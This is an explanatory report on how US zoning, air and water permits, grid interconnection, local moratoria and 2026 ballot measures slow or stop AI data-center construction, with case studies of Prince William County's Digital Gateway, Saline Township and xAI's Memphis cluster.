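# Permits, zoning and environmental approvals as a brake on AI data-center construction

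## The approvals a data center needs and who grants them

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the computers companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. It draws electricity around the clock, needs cooling, and usually has backup generators on site. In the United States, its owner needs permission for the use of the land, the buildings, the generators' exhaust, the water and the grid connection. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026), a handout for lawmakers, is headlined "No single agency approves a data center", and other states divide approvals among agencies in much the same way.

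Officials who want to stop a project can refuse or delay an approval they have not yet granted (*withholding*), or suspend, revoke or void one the project already holds (*withdrawal*). How quickly can either one halt the expansion of AI data centers?

### From land purchase to operation

A hypothetical company wants to build a one-gigawatt AI campus on farmland at the edge of an American county. It plans to take most of its power from the grid, run gas turbines on the site until the grid connection is ready, and keep diesel generators as backup. The company can buy the land without a permit, but it needs permits to build there.

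Zoning comes first. A zoning code divides a town or county into districts and lists the land uses permitted in each. If the list includes data centers, a company can build one *by right*, meaning that staff check its plans against the ordinance and no elected official votes. Loudoun County, Virginia, used to tell the public that it had to approve any by-right data center that met its ordinance. In March 2025 its board voted 7–2 to end by-right data centers, according to *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods. A new project there now needs a special exception, which the board decides on after public hearings.

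Few codes allow a data center on farmland, so the imaginary company asks for a rezoning. This is a *discretionary approval*, which means officials may use their judgment to refuse it. Prince William County's *Reference Manual for Rezoning, Special Use Permit, and Proffer Amendment Applications* (2025) sets out the steps in another Virginia county. The applicant and county staff first agree on whether the site needs traffic, archaeological and stream studies. Staff then send the application to federal, state and local agencies for comment, and meet the applicant five to seven weeks after accepting it. The applicant should also meet the neighbors before the planning commission holds its hearing. The commission only advises the elected Board of County Supervisors. The county's *Rezonings & Proffer Amendments* explains that the board approves or denies the request at a later hearing, and that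 the applicant may volunteer conditions (proffers) to reduce the project's effects. Procedures vary considerably between counties. The *Rezoning Process* (2024) of Story County, Iowa, describes a much shorter procedure, but it can include up to three hearings before the board, and a refused applicant must wait a year to try again.

Once the land use is lawful, engineers draw up a site plan showing features such as buildings, roads and drainage. Staff usually review it against written standards. Loudoun County's *Site Plans* sets a deadline for this review, but only the time the county has the plan counts toward it.

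Building and electrical permits follow. Local building and fire officials check a data center's drawings against the codes, including the drawings for fuel storage, batteries, fire suppression and emergency power. This stage can move fairly fast. Prince William County cut the average time it spent reviewing plans for new commercial buildings from 129 days in fiscal 2008 to 65 in fiscal 2010.

The turbines and diesel generators need an air permit, and the kind depends on how much they could emit. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Air Permitting Fact Sheet* (2026) shows how one state sorts applicants. A small source can use a permit by rule, whose conditions the agency has written in advance. Standard permits also have conditions written in advance and cover certain kinds of equipment, including electric generating units. An applicant who fits neither goes through a case-by-case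 review of emissions, health effects and pollution controls, and the largest sources face further federal requirements. Agency staff use technical judgment, for instance in deciding what counts as the best available control technology, but they have much less latitude than a county board voting on a rezoning.

Federal rules require the air permit before construction starts, so a slow air review can hold up the foundations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been loosening this requirement. Its September 2025 guidance lets companies begin work unrelated to emissions without the permit, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Issues Air Permit Guidance to Speed Data Center Projects* (2025). In May 2026 it proposed changing the definition of construction, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026) reported. Under the proposal, a company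 could build its data halls without the permit and would need it only when starting work on the turbines. In comments published by the California Attorney General, a group of states objected that the EPA was abandoning a nearly fifty-year-old reading of the law.

A data center may need separate state approval for its water supply or wastewater. A company that buys water from an existing utility and sends its wastewater to an existing sewer deals mainly with those utilities. In Utah, a project that wants its own water rights must apply to the State Engineer, and one that discharges directly into a river or groundwater may need an individual permit from the Division of Water Quality.

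Connecting to the grid is mostly a matter of engineering and contract. A data center that needs several hundred megawatts or more usually connects to the high-voltage transmission system, and either the transmission provider or the local utility studies the effect. No federal standard governs that study, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM, whose region includes Virginia, to justify their rules for large users or reform them. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that PJM responded in November with a plan to study large users and new power plants together in a single one-year review. This is a proposal and gives little indication of how long companies wait today.

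The last approval is the certificate of occupancy. The company may not lawfully use the finished halls until building and fire officials have inspected them and signed off.

| Approval | Who decides | Discretionary? | Duration in official sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special use permit | Elected county board or city council | Yes | 9–12 months in Prince William County; 2–3 months in Story County |
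| Site plan | Local staff; in some places a planning board | Usually no, if the plan meets the ordinance | 60 days of county time in Loudoun County |
| Building and electrical permits | Local building and fire officials | No, if the drawings meet the codes | 65 days of county time for building plans in Prince William County, fiscal 2010 |
| Air permit | State agency, sometimes a local one | Partly; technical judgment within set criteria | TCEQ targets: 45 days for the simplest permits, 285 for a new case-by-case permit, 365 for a federal major-source permit |
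| Water supply and discharge | Local utility; state agencies for new water rights or direct discharge | Partly | No total; the Utah Legislature lists a 20-day protest period for water rights and at least 30 days of comment on individual discharge permits |
| Grid interconnection | Utility or transmission provider; a state commission for some contracts | Mostly engineering and contract | No national standard; one year in PJM's proposal, per Howland |
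| Certificate of occupancy | Local building and fire officials | No, if the building passes | No fixed period; follows final inspection |

Many of these reviews run at the same time, so the total wait depends on the longest sequence of dependent steps. Based on the Virginia figures, a rezoning, a site plan and a building permit take 13 to 16 months in sequence, and even the slowest Texas air permit would take less time than that if the agency meets its target. The real wait is probably longer, because the county's review times for site and building plans exclude the time the applicant's engineers spend on corrections. *General Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart for Maryland by the engineering firm Rodgers Consulting, allows 12 to 24 months for rezoning alone. Adding the preliminary plan, site plan, engineering drawings, grading permit and building permit brings the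 total to 39 to 65 months if no steps overlap. A by-right site skips the rezoning, but the remaining steps still take more than two years in sequence.

### Why the authority is divided

The county board comes first in the sequence because the Constitution does not give the federal government general control over private land. The states hold that control as part of their authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. By statute, they have given most of it to towns and counties, on the view that local officials can best judge local roads, wells and neighborhoods. Utah has one title of its code for municipal land use and another for county land use. Virginia, Texas and Illinois also generally leave zoning to local governments, according to a legal guide on Mondaq.

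Because states delegate this power, they can narrow it or take it back. A West Virginia law forbids counties and municipalities from limiting the creation of data centers "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. In Utah, a state body called the Military Installation Development Authority replaces the city or county as the land-use decision-maker within its own project areas. Virginia took the milder step of setting mandatory review times for local site plans starting in July 2025, according to Land Development Services' *Technical Bulletin #25-06* (2025), a notice to applicants in Fairfax County.

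Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA sets national limits on common pollutants, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves the plan, the state issues the air permits. Every plan must include New Source Review, the program for permits issued before construction, as the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, explained in a Texas case.

This arrangement limits what a president can speed up. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to ease permitting for data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, cost at least $500 million or protect national security. The order does not override state permitting, zoning or energy rules, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. States with their own air programs have kept their own timelines.

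Authority over grid connections is split awkwardly between federal and state regulators. FERC regulates interstate transmission, while states oversee local utilities and most decisions about where power plants and lines go. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of an earlier PJM plan for large users, partly because it found that PJM's scheme for cutting power to data centers that lack matching new generation intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

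A data center needs federal approval only if the project has certain features. The Congressional Research Service found no federal requirement that applies to all data-center energy projects. If the imaginary company fills a wetland, it needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers in most states. An interstate gas pipeline to feed its turbines would need a FERC certificate, and a new reactor would need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the project is on federal land, the agency that manages the land must also agree. These federal decisions can require review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes agencies study the environmental effects of their own actions. They can also require historic-preservation review, which the law firm Holland & Hart notes applies where a project has a federal connection. A campus on dry private land, with gas from an in-state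 pipeline, might need no federal permit, although state officials would still apply federal air and water law to it.

### Approval time and building time

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that his AI company, xAI, had brought a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips online in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives the same figure, compared with the 24 months the company had heard it would take, and says that doubling the cluster took another 92 days.

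These are xAI's own figures, and it is not quite clear when the count began. Fortune reported that xAI did not select the site until June. But counting back 122 days from the announcement gives early May, and xAI says it broke ground that month, so June may be when the choice became public. A difference of a month would not change the comparison much.

xAI's reuse of an existing building matters more. The company converted a shuttered Electrolux factory, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, and the site runs at about 300 megawatts, less than a third of the hypothetical campus's power. Reusing a factory avoids much of the construction and probably some of the approvals. Getting power was harder, and the gas turbines xAI brought in led to a long dispute over air permits. Bisnow also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that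 large training clusters built by firms such as Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took around 15 months to build.

A 15-month construction period is about as long as local approvals take, according to Virginia's official figures. xAI built its Memphis data center so quickly that a nine-month rezoning would have taken more than twice as long, as would a case-by-case air permit that Texas issued exactly on target. Getting electricity can take even longer. The Congressional Research Service notes that a data center can typically be built faster than a new power plant, and some developers have told the trade press that generating their own power is quicker than waiting for the utility. A company that generates its own power depends less on the utility and more on the state's air regulator.

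Officials can slow a builder this fast more dependably by withholding approval than by enforcing rules. The company can't build the campus unless the board votes to rezone the land, and the board can refuse without proving that anyone broke a rule. But a refusal affects only what officials have not yet approved. If a county rejects the second half of a campus, the first half keeps running, and the company can try the next county or look for another empty factory.

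Officials or a court can withdraw an approval even after a hall is half built or a turbine is running, but they usually must first find a violation or a legal defect. The owner may also have a *vested right* to finish under the rules in force when officials approved the project or work substantially began. Unless officials can order work to stop while they investigate, the builder may finish before they decide. If a four-month revocation proceeding had opened in Memphis on the day construction began, the cluster would have been coming online as the hearing officer reached a decision.

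## How a local government refuses a site, and how the refusal is challenged

An elected board has wide freedom to refuse a rezoning, but state law sets the procedure it must follow, and some states also forbid it to exclude a lawful land use entirely. The outcomes of two large projects depended on those limits. In Virginia, residents used a mistake over a newspaper notice to void the rezonings for a complex of up to 37 data centers. In Michigan, a farming township refused a campus for OpenAI and Oracle, but the developer sued and had approval within five weeks.

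### From application to vote

A rezoning moves land into a different zoning district, which changes what its owner may build there. A special use permit allows one particular use without changing the district, usually on conditions such as a noise limit. Both need a vote. *Board of County Supervisors v. Oak Valley Homeowners Association* (Raphael, 2026), a Virginia Court of Appeals opinion, follows one set of rezonings in Prince William County through each stage.

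Planning staff write a report recommending approval or denial, and the planning commission adds its own advice. The county then advertises a hearing before the elected board. In late 2023 Virginia required two newspaper notices at least six days apart, with the first no more than 14 days before the vote, and the notices had to list where residents could read the proposed ordinance. At the hearing the developer and the staff present, residents comment, and the board votes. Anyone challenging the vote over defective notice has 30 days to sue.

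In July 2026, after a five-hour hearing, Prince William County's supervisors followed their staff's advice and voted 8–0 to refuse a project called Dulles South. WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* gives the project's size as 43 million square feet of data centers on about 1,940 acres. The board stopped the project at an early stage by refusing to amend the comprehensive plan, the county's long-range guide to land use. The amendment would not have permitted any building, but it would have cleared the way for the rezoning.

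Boards can also refuse the equipment a data center depends on. In September 2026 the same supervisors unanimously rejected a substation that the utility Dominion Energy wanted to build on Vint Hill Road (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). Dominion had called the project essential to a reliable grid for homes and hospitals as well as data centers.

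### Ending by-right approval in Prince William County

In 2016 Prince William County created a Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District, which added rules to the ordinary zoning of office and industrial land near high-voltage lines. Companies could build data centers there by right. Kiser (2026) reported in *Prince William County Mulls Ending By-Right Data Center Development* that data centers could have replaced Jiffy Lube Live, a concert venue, without a county vote.

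The supervisors began repealing this arrangement in March 2026, halted the work in May and started again in June with a new text. The planning commission took it up in July, but the county re-advertised the hearing and moved it to September to ensure it met the notice rules, according to the Prince William County Planning Commission's *Zoning Text Amendment to the Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District* (2026). The board adopted the change unanimously on September 22.

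The repeal has large exceptions. Prince William County's *DPA2026-00006* (2026) explains that land already in the zone keeps its by-right status if it passes any one of five tests. The draft ordinance shows what they are. Four depend on something the county had done by the day of adoption:

- The board had accepted a developer's proffers for a data center on the site.
- Staff had approved a preliminary plan.
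- Staff had approved a final plan.
- A zoning official had ruled in writing that a data center was allowed, and the time to appeal had passed.

The fifth test covers a project if county staff accept its application or site plan for review by December 21, 2026. In each case, the draft also requires the developer to have taken on substantial expenses or obligations to pursue the project. These tests resemble the law of vested rights.

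A new data center now needs a special use permit on other office, industrial and general business land. The draft prohibits data centers in agricultural and residential districts.

The change has little immediate effect on construction because it exempts buildings that are finished or under way. It may have led some developers to apply sooner. In April the law firm Venable, in *Prince William County Moves to Eliminate By-Right Data Center Development* (2026), urged developers to act before the rules changed, and the fifth test gave them another 90 days after the vote. The county will publish a map of the qualifying land only after that period closes, so the remaining by-right capacity is not yet known. Residents rallied in October for a 12-month pause on new applications.

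Neighboring Loudoun County ended by-right data centers in 2025 and has considered going further. *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* (Fitzgerald and Yurrita, 2026) reported that the county's board postponed a decision on ending the protection of 23 projects already in progress. Ending that protection would have had a much quicker effect than a rule for future applicants.

### The Prince William Digital Gateway

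The Digital Gateway began in late 2020, when landowners near Manassas National Battlefield Park approached county supervisors about selling to data-center developers. In November 2022, the board amended its comprehensive plan to allow the project. The developers Compass Datacenters (backed by Brookfield Asset Management) and QTS (owned by Blackstone) then applied for three rezonings. Together they covered 1,760 acres of mostly agricultural land and would have allowed about 22 million square feet of buildings.

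GlobeSt (2022) put the project's power at 1 gigawatt at the planning stage, while W.Media's *QTS walks away from 2,100-acre Digital Gateway project in Northern Virgina* (2026) gave a maximum of 5 gigawatts. Even the lower figure is more than three times the power of xAI's first Memphis site.

The planning commission recommended denial in November 2023. So did the staff, partly because the developers had not submitted exact building footprints. The board scheduled its hearing for December 12, and on November 20 its clerk emailed *The Washington Post* to place the hearing notices. The newspaper replied that she had to confirm the order by 3 p.m. the next day. She did not, and the first notice, due on November 28, did not run.

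The county kept the hearing date and published notices on December 2, 5 and 9 instead. The first two notices were only three days apart. The third appeared three days before the hearing, although the county's own ordinance required at least five days between the second notice and the hearing. Residents could not read the proposed ordinances at the clerk's office until December 7.

Supervisor Robert Weir moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice, but the motion failed 5–3. The meeting then ran for 27 hours, including more than 17 hours of public comment. During the night the developers submitted revised proffers, which staff had no time to check thoroughly. A motion to deny the rezonings tied 4–4, and a motion to approve them passed 4–3 with one abstention. The chair, Ann Wheeler, cast the deciding vote a few weeks before her term ended, so a delay for proper notice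 might have put the decision before a different board.

Two groups of landowners sued within the 30 days. One judge dismissed the first suit, accepting that the newspaper was to blame for the missing notice. A second judge, Kimberly Irving, held a five-day trial on the same question, found the clerk at fault and voided all three rezonings in August 2025. The developers and the county appealed.

The appeals court first had to decide whether the neighbors had *standing*, the right to bring the case. In Virginia a neighbor must own or occupy property close to the site and face a harm that the general public does not. The residents described noise, damage to their wells, lost views and lower property values. One kept polo horses that were sensitive to noise. The court held that the residents needed someone with standing against each rezoning, and that one person, who lived 986 feet away, was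 enough for the southern one.

The county and the developers also argued that residents who knew about the hearing, some of whom had spoken at it, could not complain about how it was advertised. Raphael rejected this argument because, he wrote, a resident's knowledge can excuse a missing letter to that resident, but newspaper notices protect the whole public. He acknowledged that missing a deadline by one day could undo months of planning, but wrote that the legislature had chosen a strict rule. On March 31, 2026, the court unanimously held that the rezonings were void from the start.

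The county and Compass gave up in April. QTS asked the Virginia Supreme Court to hear the case, then withdrew this last appeal on July 2 and ended the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). The court had kept a ban on construction in force throughout the appeals. When QTS announced its decision, it pointed to a $5 billion investment elsewhere in Virginia, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026).

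In principle, the county could easily have cured the defect by advertising a new hearing and voting again, but that required a majority that still wanted the project. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) noted in November that the 2022 plan amendment had survived. Another developer could cite it in a new application, but the board would still have to rezone the land.

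### When a court will overturn a refusal

The Digital Gateway plaintiffs had to show only that the board had skipped a required step, not that its decision was bad. When a local government follows the required procedure in refusing a site, the developer usually has to challenge the decision itself.

One argument is that the refusal was arbitrary, meaning that it had no reasonable basis. This is hard to win, because courts generally presume that an elected board acted reasonably. Virginia courts uphold a decision if it was "fairly debatable", meaning that the evidence could lead reasonable people to different conclusions, even if the judge would have voted the other way. The test also protects approvals. In *Newberry Station Homeowners Ass’n v. Bd. of Supervisors of Fairfax County* (2014), as summarized by Justia, the Virginia Supreme Court sided with a board whose approval residents had challenged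 on this ground. A board that can point to evidence on traffic, noise or fire protection is in a fairly strong position. Its refusal is more open to challenge if it gives no reason, or if it has already approved a similar application next door.

A developer can also argue that the refusal contradicts the comprehensive plan. Some states require zoning to be consistent with the plan, while Virginia treats it mainly as a guide. A refusal looks harder to justify if the plan marks the site for industry. But the plan often supports the board's decision. Prince William's staff cited the county's plan against Dulles South, and a data center on farmland will usually conflict with a plan that calls for farming.

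The third argument, *exclusionary zoning*, concerns the municipality's zoning as a whole, so it can succeed even if the refusal of a particular site was reasonable. In Michigan, a local government may not totally ban a lawful and economically viable land use if it has suitable land and there is a "demonstrated need" for the use (Michigan Public, 2026). A township that has zoned no land for data centers is vulnerable to this claim, and a small rural township is quite likely to have zoned none.

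More refusals are reaching the courts. On December 4, Key (2026) reported two new suits against Loudoun's board in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*.

### Saline Township

Saline Township, near Ann Arbor, Michigan, has 2,277 residents. The developer Related Digital wanted to build a data center there on about 250 acres of a 575-acre farmland site. The data center's planned capacity is 1.4 gigawatts, according to the website devtake. On September 10, 2025, the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the site. The treasurer said the project conflicted with the master plan and that the fire and emergency services were not ready for it.

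Two days later Related Digital and the landowners sued, calling the refusal arbitrary and exclusionary. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, thought the exclusionary claim was a serious problem because the township had no industrial areas, Planet Detroit (2025) reported. Its litigation attorney explained at a public meeting that a court would also look at need beyond the township, according to The Sun Times News, so the township could not defend the refusal simply by saying that its own residents did not need a data center.

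Saline also faced a financial risk, because the plaintiffs warned that they might add a claim for damages. Lucas told residents that a court had recently ordered a township in northern Michigan to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, an outcome he called rare but possible. The same award against Saline would come to about $22,000 per resident. Related Digital belongs to a real-estate group that puts its development and acquisition activity at more than $60 billion. For a developer of that size, a zoning suit costs little compared with losing the site.

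Prince William County could afford to litigate, using its own attorneys and an outside law firm in a case with an administrative record of more than 66,000 pages. A township of two thousand people cannot risk losing, so it may have to settle a case it might win. Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils".

The parties settled through a *consent judgment*, an agreement that a judge enters as a court order. The judgment, filed on October 15, zoned the land for industry and required the township to let the project proceed. In return, Related Digital agreed to pay $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund. It also accepted a 55-decibel noise limit and a ban on using water for cooling, and promised not to expand. The township had some bargaining power. The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to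 Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response* shows that the company had offered $5 million for fire services and agreed to $8 million when the board asked for it.

Residents have since tried several ways to undo the deal. In January 2026 the board changed its zoning map, and some residents complained that this blocked a referendum. Related Digital replied that the board had only updated the map to match the judgment, ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported. One resident asked the court to let her join the case and to set aside the settlement, arguing that the board had broken the state's open-meetings law. The court refused. By the hearing, the developers had paid the utility a nonrefundable $40 million deposit and $2 billion of specialized equipment was on order, according to Planet Detroit.

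The project's groundbreaking was in June 2026. In July the township approved a much smaller tax break than the one requested, and in August a resident asked the State Tax Commission to stop it, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026). That dispute is about the project's taxes and does not affect its right to build.

The one lasting benefit Lucas saw for the township is that having an industrial site now helps it defend against another exclusionary-zoning claim. Under a rule like Michigan's, a place that has already accepted a data center is in a stronger position to refuse the next one. A rural township that wants no data centers might do better to zone a suitable site before a developer chooses one.

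### Predictable rules or a local veto

Developers want to know whether they will be able to build before they spend heavily. Compass spent several years and tens of millions of dollars on the Digital Gateway and won the board's vote, then lost the project because a clerk had not answered an email. Associations of home builders and commercial real-estate companies supported the developers in the appeal. Industry supporters have argued that special use permits create barriers and delays. By-right zoning avoids much of this uncertainty, and a county can still write noise limits and setbacks into the code. In Saline, landowners joined the suit because they wanted to use their land for the project.

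Residents answer that they will live beside the result, and that general rules don't suit a campus this large. One Digital Gateway neighbor expected 10 to 15 years of construction within sight of his yard. The evidence in that case gives residents some support. County staff lacked the expertise to check the developers' promises about noise, and Weir apologized to the closest neighborhoods because nobody had studied the noise or the views there. A public vote lets residents demand such checks and studies before construction starts, and vote out supervisors who ignore them.

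Residents do not get a veto of their own. In July 2025 the Virginia Court of Appeals rejected a claim that supervisors had a legal duty to "listen to and consider" what people told them at the 2022 plan hearing. *Court Ruling Draws Fire from Oak Valley HOA Over Ignored Citizen Input* (Potomac Local News, 2025) reports the Oak Valley Homeowners Association's sharp criticism of the ruling. Saline's board agreed with its residents but could not afford to hold out.

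The developers' case is strongest when a county changes its rules after a company has committed money, and Prince William's five tests address much of that complaint. The case is weaker for a new site on farmland. A company that needs a rezoning knows from the start that the board may refuse, and the company can make its land purchase conditional on the vote.

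## Local moratoria and ballot measures

A local government that wants no data centers can reject applications one at a time, with a hearing and perhaps a lawsuit for each. It can also avoid case-by-case decisions by adopting a *moratorium*, a temporary halt to accepting, reviewing or granting a class of applications. Hundreds of cities and counties had adopted moratoria by the fall of 2026, and voters in some places had approved permanent bans.

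### How a moratorium works

A city council or county board usually adopts a moratorium by ordinance. The ordinance describes the problem, defines the projects covered and sets an end date. If the council must first publish notice and hold hearings, developers have a few weeks to file applications before the pause begins. Many states therefore allow an emergency ordinance that takes effect at once, often by a supermajority vote. In November, the mayor of Boise, Idaho, proposed a pause on "mega data centers" on a Friday, and the council adopted it the next Tuesday with immediate effect, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*.

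Some New England towns put data-center moratoria to a vote. Hollis, Maine, votes on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium that would begin the same day. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, reported for the election tracker Ballotpedia that it would cover new or expanded data centers of at least 2,500 square feet, counting access roads and parking lots. The town's select board lowered that threshold from 25,000 square feet in November, so the moratorium would cover even data centers the size of a house.

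Most moratoria stop officials from taking new applications. Edmond, Oklahoma, won't accept rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center. Because its moratorium covers expansions, the city can also delay the later phases of a campus. The AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*, a guide to local policy, lists banning the expansion of existing data centers among local governments' powers.

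Applications already on file are harder to stop. A moratorium ordinance may exempt or freeze them, and a developer with a vested right can usually finish the project regardless of the ordinance's terms. In most states an application alone does not create a vested right, but Washington State applies the rules in force on the day a developer files a complete building-permit application.

### How long a pause may last

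State law sets the maximum length of a local moratorium, and the states differ widely. In California, a city council can adopt a 45-day urgency moratorium by a four-fifths vote, then extend it after a hearing to a total of two years. Maine's limit is 180 days, but a town can renew the moratorium for further 180-day periods if the problem persists and the town is making reasonable progress on it. New Jersey forbids moratoria on development applications unless a qualified health professional certifies in writing a clear and imminent danger to health, and it limits those moratoria to six months. Where a statute sets no limit, courts generally ask whether the length is reasonable.

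Some local governments may lack the power to declare a moratorium. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to declare one after hearing doubts about their legal authority, according to *The Rack Report* (2026), a quarterly review by the law firm Perkins Coie. Texas counties have only the powers the legislature gives them, and the state's moratorium statute is written for cities. Virginia's Supreme Court held in 1975 that Fairfax County could not suspend the filing of site and subdivision plans. The Prince William residents who want a 12-month pause would probably face the same objection.

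A council normally extends a moratorium by voting again before it expires. Baltimore County, Maryland, added a year to its pause in September, according to *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* (Bansil, 2026). To make a halt permanent, the local government or its voters must change the zoning code or the land-use plan. Deseret News (2026) reported in May that most local restrictions ran for six to 12 months and that only four places had permanent bans. Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that most councils present the pause as time to write standards. A developer who can meet the new standards may then apply.

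Writing the standards can take longer than planned. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August. Three months later, its council debated the proposed zoning rules for more than three hours and sent part of the package back to the planning commission.

### Four pauses compared

In September, Pima County, Arizona, which surrounds Tucson, narrowly passed one of the shorter pauses, at 120 days. The county cited public health and a revision of its zoning code, according to Cree in *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*. A rezoning in Prince William County takes at least nine months, so a four-month pause early in a process that long might have little effect on a developer. Pima County could extend the pause, but the first vote was close, so an extension may not pass.

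Commissioners in Palm Beach County, Florida, unanimously approved a one-year pause on new hyperscale (very large) AI data centers (Dorsainvil, 2026, *Palm Beach County commissioners unanimously approve moratorium*). Edmond's pause covers data centers generally. Its city council voted 5–0 on November 9 to extend it by nearly eight months, to June 30, 2027.

Memphis, where xAI built its first large cluster, almost adopted the longest pause of the four. An 18-month moratorium failed on a 6–6 city council vote, and the council then passed a 135-day version 7–5 on October 20. If the period runs from that vote, it ends in early March 2027. The draft ordinance mentions concerns including backup generators, substations, battery storage and air quality. The council has kept working on permanent rules.

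The pause probably has little effect on xAI's existing Memphis sites, because it would apply only if xAI sought a new city approval that the ordinance covers. Whether an expansion would count depends on the ordinance's definitions, which Greenwood does not report. The city has no authority over xAI's operations across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The pause could matter more for a new site in Memphis, because it lasts 13 days longer than xAI says it needed to build the first cluster.

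### The constitutional limit

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a regulation that goes too far can count as a taking. Landowners claimed that two building moratoria were takings in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2002. The agency, created by California and Nevada, had imposed the moratoria back to back while it wrote a plan to protect Lake Tahoe. Together they stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around the lake for 32 months between 1981 and 1984.

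The landowners argued that they could make no economic use of their lots during those months, and that this was automatically a taking, regardless of the agency's reasons. They relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), which held that a regulation removing all economically beneficial use of land requires compensation in almost every case. The Court refused, 6–3, to extend that rule to a temporary freeze. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a court must consider the whole property, including its future use, and that land regains its value when a moratorium ends. He added that an automatic rule would make routine permit delays expensive and push officials into hasty decisions.

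After the case, a landowner can still challenge a moratorium by asking a court to weigh how much the regulation cost the owner, how far it upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action. Stevens wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but he would not make one year a fixed limit. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, said that owners had in practice been unable to build for almost six years, because a court order and a new plan followed the moratoria. He saw little difference between a ban that long and a permanent one.

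A data-center company would usually have a weaker takings claim than the Tahoe owners, because the county has paused only one use and the company can still farm the land, lease it or build a warehouse. The claim would be stronger if the company had already bought equipment in reliance on a permit, or if the county kept renewing the pause without working on any rules. A successful claim normally brings money rather than a permit, but the threat of damages could still deter a small township, as it did in Saline.

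State law is probably the more serious constraint. A developer can ask a court to void a moratorium on the grounds that the local government had no power to adopt it, did not give proper notice or exceeded the statutory time limit. None of these arguments requires proof of financial loss. A permanent ban can also face the exclusionary-zoning claim that Related Digital used in Michigan. A short pause is easier to defend because data centers remain a lawful use afterward.

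### The 2026 ballot measures

By Ballotpedia's count, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centers by November 4 and chose tighter control in 46 of them. Six of the votes took place earlier in the year and 41 on November 3. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the November results by type.

| Measure on November 3 | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
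| Partial ban, such as a ban on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Zoning for areas that had none | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Rejected |
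| Rezoning or permission for particular land | 5 | Rejected |
| Terms for a village's negotiations with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | Rejected |

Only the last of these results, in Harwood, North Dakota, favored data centers. Voters there rejected the review requirement 325 to 105. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that the requirement would not have affected the multibillion-dollar campus Applied Digital already had under way there, and that the mayor objected to reading the result as a simple referendum on data centers.

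Of the 40 restrictive results, 20 imposed a ban or a pause, and nine were non-binding votes. Many measures set the threshold at 25 megawatts of peak demand, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's survey. That is about a twelfth of the power of xAI's first Memphis site, so a ban at that level rules out any large AI campus but allows a small commercial data center.

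Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, had already adopted a permanent ban in June, when voters passed Measure NDC. The measure, which the city council put on the ballot, amended the land-use part of the city's general plan to prohibit data centers. An early report in the Miami Herald's *Map Shows Where Data Center Bans Could Strike Next* put support at 86%, and McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* later gave 88%. Under California law, only another public vote can repeal a measure that voters have adopted, unless the measure provides otherwise, so a future council could not simply rezone for a data center.

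Residents, rather than councils, started most of these votes. Montminy notes that 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had counted by September qualified by petition. Some were initiatives, which propose a new law, and others were referendums on something the council had already approved. Petitions can require few signatures. In Wilmington, Ohio, opponents of a $6 billion data center needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote on its rezoning, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. Voters rejected all four Wilmington rezonings in November.

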